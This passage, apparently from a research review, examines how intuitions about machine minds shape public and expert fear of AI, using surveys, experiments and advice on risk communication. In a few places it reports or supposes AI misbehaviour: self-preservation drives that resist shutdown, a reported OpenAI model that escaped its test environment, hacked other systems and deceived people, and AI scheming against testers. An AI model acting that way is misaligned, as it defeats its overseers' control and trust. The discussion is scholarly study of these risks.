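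A sample can misstate the average level of fear and still give an accurate estimate of an experiment's effect. If a story about an autonomous machine adds half a point to everyone's fear, an experiment will detect that half point whether its participants started out calm or anxious. The estimate can be biased, however, if the effect depends on who is reading. People who talk to chatbots every day may be less affected by a description of an imaginary one, and they are more common on Prolific. Pauketat and colleagues compared levels of opinion, so their results don't show whether the links between intuitions and fear differ too. Even the national sample came from survey panels, which miss people who never join one.

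Results from the United States may carry over to Britain fairly well. Myers and Everett found the inference from intelligence to morality among people in the UK, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same wave of warnings in September 2026. There is less reason to be confident about countries further afield. Conflicting interests fed conspiracy beliefs about AI much more in China than in the United States, and people's fear of AI at work in Turkey, Japan and China didn't follow the pattern that Dong and colleagues found in most other countries. A predictor that explains a few percent of the worry in the United States might explain more, or none, of the worry in Turkey.

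## Whether AI experts share the intuitions

Most participants in the surveys and experiments so far had no special knowledge of AI. People who build language models for a living might be more inclined to see them as mechanisms. Researchers can compare experts' answers to questions about machine minds with the public's, and check whether the experts who see more of a mind in AI also see more danger in it. If training does change people's answers, it might have removed an intuition or only taught them to overrule it.

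### The same questions for researchers and the public

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults the same questions in May 2024. The researchers had published in leading machine learning venues in 2022. Only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part, but the invitation described the topic only as AI, so interest in machine consciousness probably didn't determine who responded.

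Most of the questions were about subjective experience, the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, for example by seeing or feeling pain. Researchers and the public made similar forecasts. The median researcher put the chance that an AI with subjective experience already existed at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. Researchers disagreed with one another much more than they did with the public. For 2100, the middle half of researchers' answers ranged from 30% to 95%.

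The groups differed more clearly on the chance that AI will never have subjective experience. The median member of the public put it at 25% and the median researcher at 10%. The feeling that machines are the wrong kind of thing to have a mind may therefore be weaker among researchers, though at least a quarter of them put the chance at 50% or higher.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked when an AI would more likely than not have each of eight capacities. People could answer 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" or never. The table scores these answers from 1 to 4, so a higher average means a later date. A positive d means the public expected the capacity later than researchers did.

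| Capacity | AI researchers | Public | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 1.72 | 1.60 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Perception and awareness | 1.77 | 2.31 | 0.58 |
| Motivation and action | 2.10 | 2.63 | 0.55 |
| Subjective experience | 2.36 | 2.51 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Self-awareness | 2.61 | 2.78 | 0.18 |
| Pleasure and suffering | 2.68 | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| Free will | 2.75 | 2.86 | 0.11 (not significant) |
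| Emotions | 2.84 | 3.23 | 0.43 |

Experts and the public expected machines to gain the capacities in almost the same order, with intelligence first and emotions last, so experts seem to share the common intuition that machines will think long before they feel. But experts expected several capacities sooner than the public did. One was motivation, which the survey defined as having and acting on desires and preferences, so knowing how AI works evidently doesn't stop people from thinking that a machine could have desires.

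The two groups may have understood the words differently, though. An engineer who trains systems with rewards might say that a chess program has preferences because it ranks some positions above others. A layperson might take "desires" to mean longing and reasonably answer "never".

### What a machine could do without feeling

The survey listed 13 tasks and asked which of them an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. These are some of the results:

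| Task | AI researchers who thought it needs experience | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 43% | 68% |
| Act as a fair judge | 33% | 61% |
| Write a complex book | 34% | 56% |
| Teach | 23% | 38% |
| Run a political campaign | 20% | 33% |
| Develop a scientific theory | 25% | 31% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 10% | 20% |

The two groups again ranked the tasks similarly. Both were most likely to think experience was necessary for therapy and least likely to think it was necessary for getting rich. For every task, a smaller share of researchers than of the public thought experience was necessary, though the difference for scientific theories could be due to chance. Researchers seem to have a weaker version of the same intuition.

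Like essentialism, this intuition could lead people to underestimate AI if they think machines will never feel. They might doubt, for example, that AI could gain political power.

Researchers were also less likely than the public to see feeling itself as dangerous. In the public sample, 59% agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, compared with 46% of researchers (d = 0.39). Still, almost half of the researchers gave an answer that seems to conflict with VanRullen's argument that danger comes from capability and goals. They may have had good reasons, such as expecting feeling to bring autonomy with it, as many readers did with Corion, or expecting people to hesitate to switch off something that can suffer.

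When asked whose opinions matter in deciding whether an AI has subjective experience, 34% of researchers rated the AI's own opinion as very or extremely important, compared with 48% of the public. This difference fits with researchers knowing that these systems learn from human writing, though a third is still a large share.

Researchers expected machines to have desires sooner than the public did, yet only 17% of them thought that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, compared with 41% of the public. Researchers build AI for a living, which gives them other reasons to dislike bans, so comparing experts with each other is a better test of whether seeing motivation in machines makes people cautious.

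### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, but participants rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5 rather than estimating probabilities.

Experts who agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this seeing AI as a controllable tool. The contrasting view is that AI is an uncontrollable agent. Experts who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to be more concerned about catastrophe. The diagram of these links omits correlations below 0.25, so each one shown represents at least 6% shared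 variance, which is close to the 8% that perceived autonomy shares with worry among the public.

About 57% of the experts agreed that present or future AIs may have a welfare of their own that people should care about, but this belief correlated only weakly with their other beliefs. Similarly, participants' fear in the crossed Corion experiments depended more on a machine's autonomy than on its feelings.

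| Statement | Experts who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn AIs off | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

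AI safety researchers and people in industry were two points apart on whether the risks are overstated, but only about a third of a point apart on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, so different views about these drives can't explain most of their disagreement about danger. They disagreed far more about whether people could stop a machine that had such drives. These averages are uncertain because the sample included at most about ten safety researchers.

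The tool and agent views are also clusters of beliefs rather than camps of people. Since 43% called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. This is a sensible position, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

The word "tool" is also ambiguous. Somebody gave Bostrom's sand-counting AI its goal, so a respondent might call it a tool because it has no goals "of its own". It would still have a reason to prevent people from turning it off. An expert can therefore see AI as a tool in this sense and still expect it to behave like an agent.

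### Does knowing the arguments change the view?

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, Bostrom's idea that agents with very different goals would share subgoals such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (r = −0.23, or about 5% of variance shared). With 111 people, the plausible range for this correlation is about −0.40 to −0.05.

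Another term was scalable oversight, which covers ways of checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among experts who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. The better-informed group had only about 25 members, so 15% is roughly four people. The gap was smaller for instrumental convergence, where 29% of the experts who knew about it saw AI as a tool, compared with 41% of the others. That gap also amounts to about three people and could easily be chance.

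Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. But skepticism could also be why some people don't know the research. Someone who already worries about AI has more reason to read about it, and may make a career of it. A computer vision researcher who thinks the subject is silly is unlikely to read about instrumental convergence. Friends and colleagues could also influence both what a person reads and what she believes.

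The way people entered the survey may also affect its results. About 10% of those invited responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that funded the study. Suppose familiarity and opinion are unrelated among experts as a whole, so that half of the familiar experts and half of the unfamiliar ones call the risks overstated. If 10% of experts respond, but only 5% of those who are both unfamiliar and worried do, then 50% of familiar respondents and 67% of unfamiliar respondents will call the risks overstated. The survey would then show a link that doesn't exist in the profession as a whole, and other patterns of response could hide a real link.

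The survey included a small experiment that avoids some of these problems. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about technology or a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. The warnings had no clear effect on opinions. This is only weak evidence against the idea that skeptics simply haven't heard the arguments, because reading one short text is not the same as knowing a field, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey. With about 22 readers per passage, the experiment would have reliably detected only a very large difference between two passages (about d = 0.85).

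In the survey, 51% of experts expected self-preservation drives to emerge, but 21% knew the standard argument for expecting them. Some of those who expected the drives without knowing the argument may have worked it out for themselves. Others may have felt that anything intelligent wants to live, because every intelligent creature they have met does. The survey results don't show whether an expert's answer came from an argument or from a folk theory of mind.

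### The reasons experts give in public

*Why They Disagree* used several language models to analyze what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each argument into premises about current facts, future events, causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimists with pessimists in pairs to find root disagreements, which would remain even if the pair settled their other differences.

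Of the root disagreements about existential risk, 40% were about causes and 26% were about forecasts, both well above the shares expected from the mix of premises in the arguments. Another 19% were about current facts and 11% were about values, both below the expected shares. The guests mostly agreed that human extinction would be terrible but disagreed about what would lead to it.

Ideas about machine minds could enter these arguments as causal claims. The pessimists' leading argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. One optimistic argument was that AI lacks the drives that would make it harmful because people design it, whereas animals evolved. This comes close to seeing AI as a tool, but it appeared in only six chains of reasoning, while the optimists reached 87 conclusions about existential risk. More optimists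 argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

The dispute may depend little on minds. Two well-known guests, for example, disagree for reasons they could debate without discussing whether the machine has a mind. Yann LeCun, an optimist, expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, which would give safety measures time to keep up. Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, says that AI will keep improving and modifying itself, and that an existential disaster allows no second chance.

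Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and some are not AI researchers. People also don't always say what persuades them. A guest who feels that mere matter can't want anything may find this too obvious to mention. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the language models had to infer. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 reconstructed chains of reasoning, but a plausible reconstruction isn't necessarily what the speaker had in mind. *Why They Disagree* does not claim to have found the private reasoning behind anyone's opinion.

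### Dualism in people who reject it

People can have intuitions that they would deny if asked. *Are You a Closet Dualist?* (Berent and Sansiveri, 2025) used a word-sorting task to look for hidden dualism. Participants see a word such as "idea", "hand", "smoke" or "brick" under a pair of labels, for example "mind" and "airy". They press one key if the word fits either label and another if it fits neither. Someone who associates minds with airy things should find this easier than sorting the same words under "mind" and "solid".

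Participants sorted mind words more accurately when "mind" appeared with "airy", and body words more accurately when "body" appeared with "solid". In two of the experiments, they also filled in questionnaires about the mind and the afterlife. Berent and Sansiveri picked out the people who leaned towards physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, and against an afterlife, 16 in one experiment and 28 in the other. Both groups were also more accurate when "mind" appeared with "airy", although the group of 16 was no faster.

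Two details make the result less striking. People counted as physicalists if they averaged below 3 on two scales from 1 to 5, and the group of 28 averaged 2.77 on the statements about mind and body, which is closer to neutral than to a firm conviction. The mind words were also abstract nouns such as "knowledge", "belief" and "opinion". No theory treats an opinion as a solid object, so a committed physicalist might find it easier to group opinions with smoke than with bricks, even if they don't think a mind could exist without its brain.

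Most participants were students, and the study did not test AI experts. Berent and Sansiveri suggest that scholars may not be immune to the bias, which is reasonable but still a guess.

If AI researchers turned out to be less dualist than the public, their training might not be the reason, because the field may attract people whose intuitions already differ. Berent and Sansiveri cite earlier findings that men show weaker dualism than women, and in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 85% of the AI researchers were men, compared with 48% of the public. Religious people also tend to show a wider gap between mental and bodily states on the afterlife test, and about 61% of the researchers gave the lowest possible rating for religiosity, compared with 33% of the public.

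### Scientists in a hurry

The evidence on how training affects intuitions is better in the natural sciences. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, asked people to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. Some statements fitted intuition, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", and others went against it, such as "the Earth revolves around the sun". If learning science erased the old intuitions, people should take about equally long to judge both kinds.

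The participants included 104 students and 48 older adults, of whom ten were science professors and eleven were humanities professors.

| Older adults | Drop in accuracy on statements that go against intuition | Extra time to answer them correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Science professors | 9 points | 0.46 seconds |
| Humanities professors | 13 points | 0.82 seconds |
| Others | 20 points | 0.72 seconds |

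Science professors gave more correct answers than the other groups and lost less accuracy when a statement went against intuition. They still slowed down on those statements, and their delay did not differ reliably from the other groups' delay. Shtulman and Harrington conclude that intuition can be "overridden but not overwritten". With only ten science professors, the study could easily have missed a real reduction in the delay. The statements also covered ten subjects, from fractions to germs, so most of the test fell outside any one professor's specialty.

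Other studies have tested scientists on questions closer to their own work. *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (Kelemen, Rottman and Seston, 2013) examined explanations that give natural things a purpose, such as the claim that the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize. Physical scientists rejected such explanations when they had time to think, but accepted more of them when hurried. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, humanities academics did the same. They accepted fewer of these explanations than college students did, but no more than the scientists. Long education seems to reduce the tendency without removing it, and a scientific education seems to reduce it no more than other kinds.

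A newer experiment, *Means to an end*, also found an effect of time pressure. Hurried participants accepted an average of 5.86 out of nine false statements about purpose, while those who had to wait before answering still accepted 4.52, about half.

This tendency matters for AI because seeing a purpose in moss or sunlight resembles seeing a goal in a machine. If both come from the same habit of thought, an engineer who knows that her program only predicts text might still briefly feel that it is trying to annoy her. But these studies were about nature, and nobody in them judged an AI.

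Shtulman and Harrington suggest that everyday language helps keep old intuitions alive. Astronomers still say "sunrise", and physicists still say "warm coat". AI researchers likewise talk about what a model "knows" or "wants", which could have a similar effect.

These results may not carry over to judgments of risk, because the professors had only a few seconds. An expert estimating the chance of a catastrophe can take hours, and with more time she may well overrule a passing feeling. However, astronomers can overrule the feeling that the sun moves because they know it doesn't. Training can teach AI experts to distrust their intuitions about machine minds, but they don't yet have a comparably settled answer about whether an advanced AI would have goals of its own.

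The most direct test would be to give experts a measure of dualism or essentialism along with questions about AI risk. Neither Dreksler and colleagues nor Field reports doing this. They measured opinions about AI, which may come from folk theories of mind, technical knowledge or both.

### When an intuition might be right

Field found that the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning and engineering concepts. This gives some support to the view that intuition misleads the experts who see AI as an agent, rather than those who see it as a tool. A chatbot talks like a person, and people readily see minds in things that do much less. On this view, an engineer who sees a tool is judging AI by how it works rather than by how it talks.

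But someone can see an AI system as an agent because she has watched it form a plan and find a way around an obstacle. Describing it as having a goal may be the best way to predict what it will do next, whether or not it feels anything. A colleague who insists that it is only a tool may be the one relying on intuition, if he feels that a thing made of silicon can't want anything. Knowing how a system works doesn't settle whether it has goals, since people have plans even though a neuroscientist can describe their brains as cells passing signals to one another.

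The skeptics also have arguments that don't depend on such feelings. One of Field's respondents wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" and that current language models have no intrinsic motivations or objectives. Researchers can test at least part of this claim about how the systems work by watching how they behave with no instructions or with conflicting ones. Researchers can also partly test the claim that self-preservation will emerge, for example by giving a system a task and seeing whether it tries to avoid being switched off before it finishes.

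Such tests can change the right answer for a particular system without changing anyone's intuitions. Dreksler and colleagues ran their survey in May 2024, when few AI systems could carry out a long task with little supervision. An expert who called AI a tool may have described those systems correctly, while one who called it an agent may have been wrong about them but right about later ones.

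## What the findings mean for risk communication

A journalist reporting that an AI system failed a safety test might describe the system as a program that produced false statements or as a schemer that lied to its testers. If folk theories of mind affect fear, her choice could affect how much her readers fear AI. Researchers have tried to measure the effect of such choices, mostly with short texts and videos.

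### Machine, tool or companion

In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 participants to watch one of three videos about language models or no video. Each video lasted under five minutes and had the same narrator and introduction to how models learn from data. The rest of each video was based on one of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining complex behavior: by its mechanism, its purpose or its intentions. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word, and the tool video gave tips for tasks such as summarizing text. In the companion video, the narrator compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

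| Capacities people rated (1 to 7) | Companion video | Machine video, tool video or no video |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The emotional group includes having intentions and free will, so the companion video raised ratings of the capacities closest to autonomy. Ratings still rose overall when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned.

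The machine and tool videos did not change these ratings. Low starting points could explain this for the emotional ratings, but the cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall. Perhaps most people already think of language models as machines, so they learned nothing new from the videos. Watching a few minutes of video about next-word prediction doesn't seem to make people attribute less of a mind to language models.

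Nine months later, the companion video had the same effect on 604 new participants. They also answered eight obscure factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional language model, and agreed with it about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched. Some of Theta's answers were self-contradictory. For example, one included the claims that people can dive at a sunken city and that diving there is completely banned. People who had watched the machine video agreed with such answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants overall. The machine video may therefore have made people more alert to bad answers without changing how much of a mind they attributed to AI.

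Chen and colleagues didn't ask about danger. In the Corion experiments, much larger changes in perceived mind came with small changes in perceived harm, so the companion video would probably have little effect on fear. It might even reduce fear, since it presented the machine as a friend.

### When only the wording changes

Changing the wording of a text seems to affect readers' beliefs less than changing its claims. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, varied whether a news story used anthropomorphic or computational metaphors. The choice of metaphor had no effect on the mental capacities that 529 people attributed to language models.

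Chance is probably not the explanation. With two equal groups, a study of that size would usually detect an effect of about d = 0.25, and the margins of error in the first video experiment imply an effect of roughly 0.4 for the companion video. A more likely reason is that the companion video spent several minutes on the claim that language models are social agents, while a metaphor in a news story is easy to overlook. Stone's result also fits the finding that the machine and tool videos had no effect, since neither gave people a new reason to see a mind.

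Earlier research had given some reason to expect wording to matter. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) cites research in which readers saw a nonhuman thing as more of a cause when it was the subject of an active verb, as in "Gemini can understand". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested such wording on 718 Americans. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into matched pairs. Where one version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

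Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. Hou and colleagues compared the changes using Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if an effect exists with how likely they are if it doesn't. For 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of human control and who is responsible for harm, the data favored no effect of wording. The results were inconclusive for the remaining outcome, and also for loss of control when the researchers analyzed only the articles about language models.

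Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they viewed AI's impact on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing, but it was unclear whether they worried more about losing control of AI. The drop in confidence is hard to interpret because the researchers compared this group's answers only with its own earlier ones, and asked different questions about testing the second time.

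Replacing "thinks" with "computes" in a single newspaper article probably won't change anyone's view of AI risk. Years of such articles might, but an experiment that takes less than an hour can't detect that effect.

### Telling people what an AI wants

People can also form beliefs about an AI's motives from a single statement, even if they talk to it afterward. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues had 310 people chat with a mental health assistant for about half an hour. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the researchers first told one group that the assistant cared about their well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a system based on the language model GPT-3, and the other half talked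 to a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

Among people told that the assistant cared, 88% believed the description, compared with 79% of those told that it had no motives and only 44% of those told that it was malicious. People in the first group also thought the assistant gave better mental health advice, although the software was the same across the groups. The descriptions had stronger effects on people who talked to the GPT-3 system.

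Suspicion may be harder to create than trust. But if the assistant seemed helpful, the third group also had half an hour of evidence against what they had heard. Warnings that AI is secretly hostile have the same problem, because many readers use a polite chatbot every day. A warning about what a more capable system might do in other circumstances doesn't conflict with that experience.

### Warnings about catastrophe

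In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with 10,800 people. They showed participants five news headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. In two of the experiments, headlines about existential risks raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such risks by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

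The experiments mainly tested the concern that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In the second experiment, existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose by a negligible 0.11 points. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. People seem able to hear about extinction and still worry about immediate harms such as deepfakes.

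Institutions may be different, because a regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them between the two kinds of harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show how existential warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A related worry is that such warnings increase hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then led to more warnings.

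A long discussion may persuade newcomers more than headlines do. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard by Soares, who argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to come and was already worried, and the study had no control group.

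People can also believe in a risk without acting on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of American voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction but don't count it among their two most important issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling from each. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. This method only compares messages with one another, so even the lowest-ranked could still persuade some people. Participants also didn't have to take any of the actions they were asked about.

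Describing a real incident may help people take the larger risks seriously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026. The first groups heard that the heads of AI companies had warned of catastrophe, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced this with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception, which they report was much more persuasive. However, they had also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups can't show how large the effect would be in the population. The incident also reminded people of *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so even a factual account can bring to mind a machine with a will of its own.

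### Metaphors, definitions and untested advice

A metaphor can simply reword a point or make a claim of its own. According to AIhub, Americans completed the sentence "AI is like ___" over 12,000 times between 2023 and 2024, and "tool", "brain" and "thief" were among the most common answers. *From tools to thieves* (2025) treats such answers as clues to perceptions that people find hard to put into words. The answers can be ambiguous, since a novelist who says "thief" may mean the AI or the company that trained it on her books.

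In a survey experiment reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than those who read about it as "Pandora's box". Pictures, including some of menacing film AIs, made no difference. The two phrases differ in whether they present AI as good or harmful, and neither implies a mind, so the result reveals little about folk theories of mind. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that metaphors also influence policy, but this claim is not an experimental result. The Regulatory Review explains his argument in *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*.

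Definitions of AI seem more promising for getting people to see less of a mind in it. The FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the two most effective definitions it tested helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data, and made them focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. Overall, 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed.

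| Advice to communicators | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Replace humanlike wording with technical wording | Two experiments found little or no immediate effect |
| Define AI as software that detects patterns | Reduced the focus on sentience, but the effect on fear is unknown |
| Start with jobs and children | People call these messages more compelling, but nobody measured what they did |
| Describe a real incident | Focus groups only |
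| Avoid extinction warnings because they distract people | Three experiments found no consistent distraction |
| Explain that a machine needs no feelings to be dangerous | No direct test |
| Explain that intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives | No direct test |
| Fit the explanation to the reader's folk theory | No direct test |

The advice that follows most directly from research on intuitions therefore has the least evidence behind it. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's folk theories first and then see which explanations work for people who hold each theory.

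### Rewriting "the AI wants to survive"

"The AI wants to survive" is short and easy to remember, but readers have to guess what the AI might do and when. A version that describes the behavior and its conditions could read, "If an AI system is working on a task and detects that people are about to switch it off, it may act to prevent this, because it can't finish the task once it is off. It could do so without feeling anything." The reason given for resisting shutdown comes from Bostrom's argument about intermediate goals.

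The retired engineer, who feels that mere matter can't want anything, will probably reject the short version, dismissing both the idea that AI has desires and the idea that it is dangerous. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that few people give this reason outright. The statement calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In about 5% of responses, people said that AI can't cause harm because it isn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous, and in 8.8% they said that it would remain under human control. More people may share the engineer's feeling without mentioning it.

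The engineer can accept the longer version without changing his beliefs about matter, just as he accepts that a thermostat keeps the heating on when someone opens a window. The longer version also raises the reasonable question of why nobody programs the system to allow a shutdown. But its many qualifications make the danger sound less urgent, and he may decide it is an ordinary bug that somebody will fix.

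A woman who thanks her satnav and felt guilty about selling her old car, for example, would accept the short version at once, and might take the risk seriously because of it. She may also infer that the AI fears death, resents its engineers or has a right to live. If her chatbot then tells her it doesn't mind being switched off, she may conclude that it is safe.

The longer version gives her a reason not to rely on that assurance, because the danger depends on the system's task and what it can do. She might still read it as "it wants to live", and the last sentence may strike her as cold. That sentence means only that an AI wouldn't need feelings to resist a shutdown, not that it couldn't have them.

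Test results would make the longer version more convincing to both readers. A communicator could report what the testers told the system, how often it resisted shutdown, and whether it still resisted after they told it to allow one. Without such results, the sentence should keep the word "may".

Hou and colleagues' results suggest that removing the word "wants" would have little effect by itself. The longer version also adds a condition and a reason, so it might have a larger effect, but nobody appears to have tested it. Detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between the two versions would take about 800 people. Showing that the difference is 0.2 larger for one kind of reader than for another would take about 3,100, even if the two kinds were equally common.

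### Whether fitting a message to intuitions is manipulation

Anyone who knows which intuitions people rely on can exploit those intuitions. A campaigner could call a spam filter "autonomous" to frighten people, and a company could call its chatbot a caring friend to win people's trust. Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn that statements like the ones they used could deceive people about an AI's motives or abilities.

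Trippenbach and colleagues recommend a strategy that raises a subtler version of this problem. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children, and to use the resulting public pressure to win measures such as safety testing and independent audits, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. The harms to children are real, and the measures could reduce them. But if the campaign doesn't tell parents that the same tests would also look for other dangers, because extinction polls badly, it is using their worry for a purpose they haven't agreed to. Telling them would let them decide for themselves whether that is a good idea.

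One possible reply to the objection is that a message should correct false inferences in either direction. If someone expects a clever machine to be kind, the message should explain that cleverness doesn't guarantee kindness. Someone who thinks a chatbot is plotting because it talks about its feelings needs to hear that such talk is poor evidence of a plot. Similarly, a physics teacher might pick an experiment because she knows her students expect heavy balls to fall faster, and the experiment would work just as well if she told them why she picked it.

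This is a good defense when the inference is false. It doesn't cover open questions, such as whether advanced AI will develop goals of its own. A communicator who "corrects" people's views on that is taking a side, and would do better to give the evidence and say that experts disagree.

Communicators also choose which mistakes to correct. A safety campaign has little reason to calm people who are afraid for bad reasons, nor does an AI company have much reason to alarm customers who trust it for bad reasons. One safeguard is to give everyone the same text. The longer sentence about shutdown might worry the engineer more and the woman with the satnav less, but if they discussed it, they would find they had been told the same thing.

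## What the findings mean for expert elicitation

Writers often use a number from a survey of experts to tell readers how likely an AI danger is. For example, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 that said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Such numbers come from expert elicitation, a structured way to get probability estimates or forecasts from specialists. If experts have intuitions about minds, those intuitions could affect these numbers at several stages.

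### From the invitation to the average

The 5% figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The team invited about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 responded. For questions about dates, each respondent gave three estimates, such as a 10% chance that AI can do a task within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's estimates and averaged the curves. For extinction, they asked for a single probability and reported the median.

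Intuitions about machine minds may affect who takes part in the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If people who feel that machines can't have aims tend to find such questions silly and refuse to answer, the survey will overstate how worried researchers are.

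In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, argues that this effect is small. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social impact of superhuman machines. This is good evidence that the figure didn't come from people who were already deeply worried about AI. It is weaker evidence that the figure didn't come from intuition, since people who have barely thought about a subject have little else to rely on.

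Choosing a different group can change the answer greatly. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience an adapted version of the extinction question, and the median answer was about 50%. That audience was self-selected, but the wording and answer format also differed, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

Experts who take part in a survey have to imagine the AI it asks about. Grace and colleagues asked people to assume "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition covers what the machines can do but not whether they have aims, so one expert may imagine a highly capable tool with no aims while another imagines a system that schemes to achieve its own.

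People can also interpret words such as "goal" and "want" differently. In the same survey, 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals". Someone can agree with that and still see AI as a tool without goals of its own, as many experts in Field's survey did. A chess program, for example, can find a surprising way to win without having chosen to play.

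The median respondent gave only one of the eleven listed traits, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. That phrase may suggest ambition. Asking whether an AI will take more computing power than its operators gave it might have produced a different answer.

### Two experts and one belief

Finally, the expert has to turn all this into one probability. Suppose that Maria and Paul both think highly capable AI is 90% likely this century. They also agree that if such an AI is goal-directed, meaning that it pursues goals without step-by-step instructions, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. But Maria thinks there is only a 10% chance that capable AI will be goal-directed, while Paul thinks there is an 80% chance. Each total is a product of three steps, where the vertical bar means "given":

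P(catastrophe) = P(capable) × P(goal-directed | capable) × P(catastrophe | capable and goal-directed)

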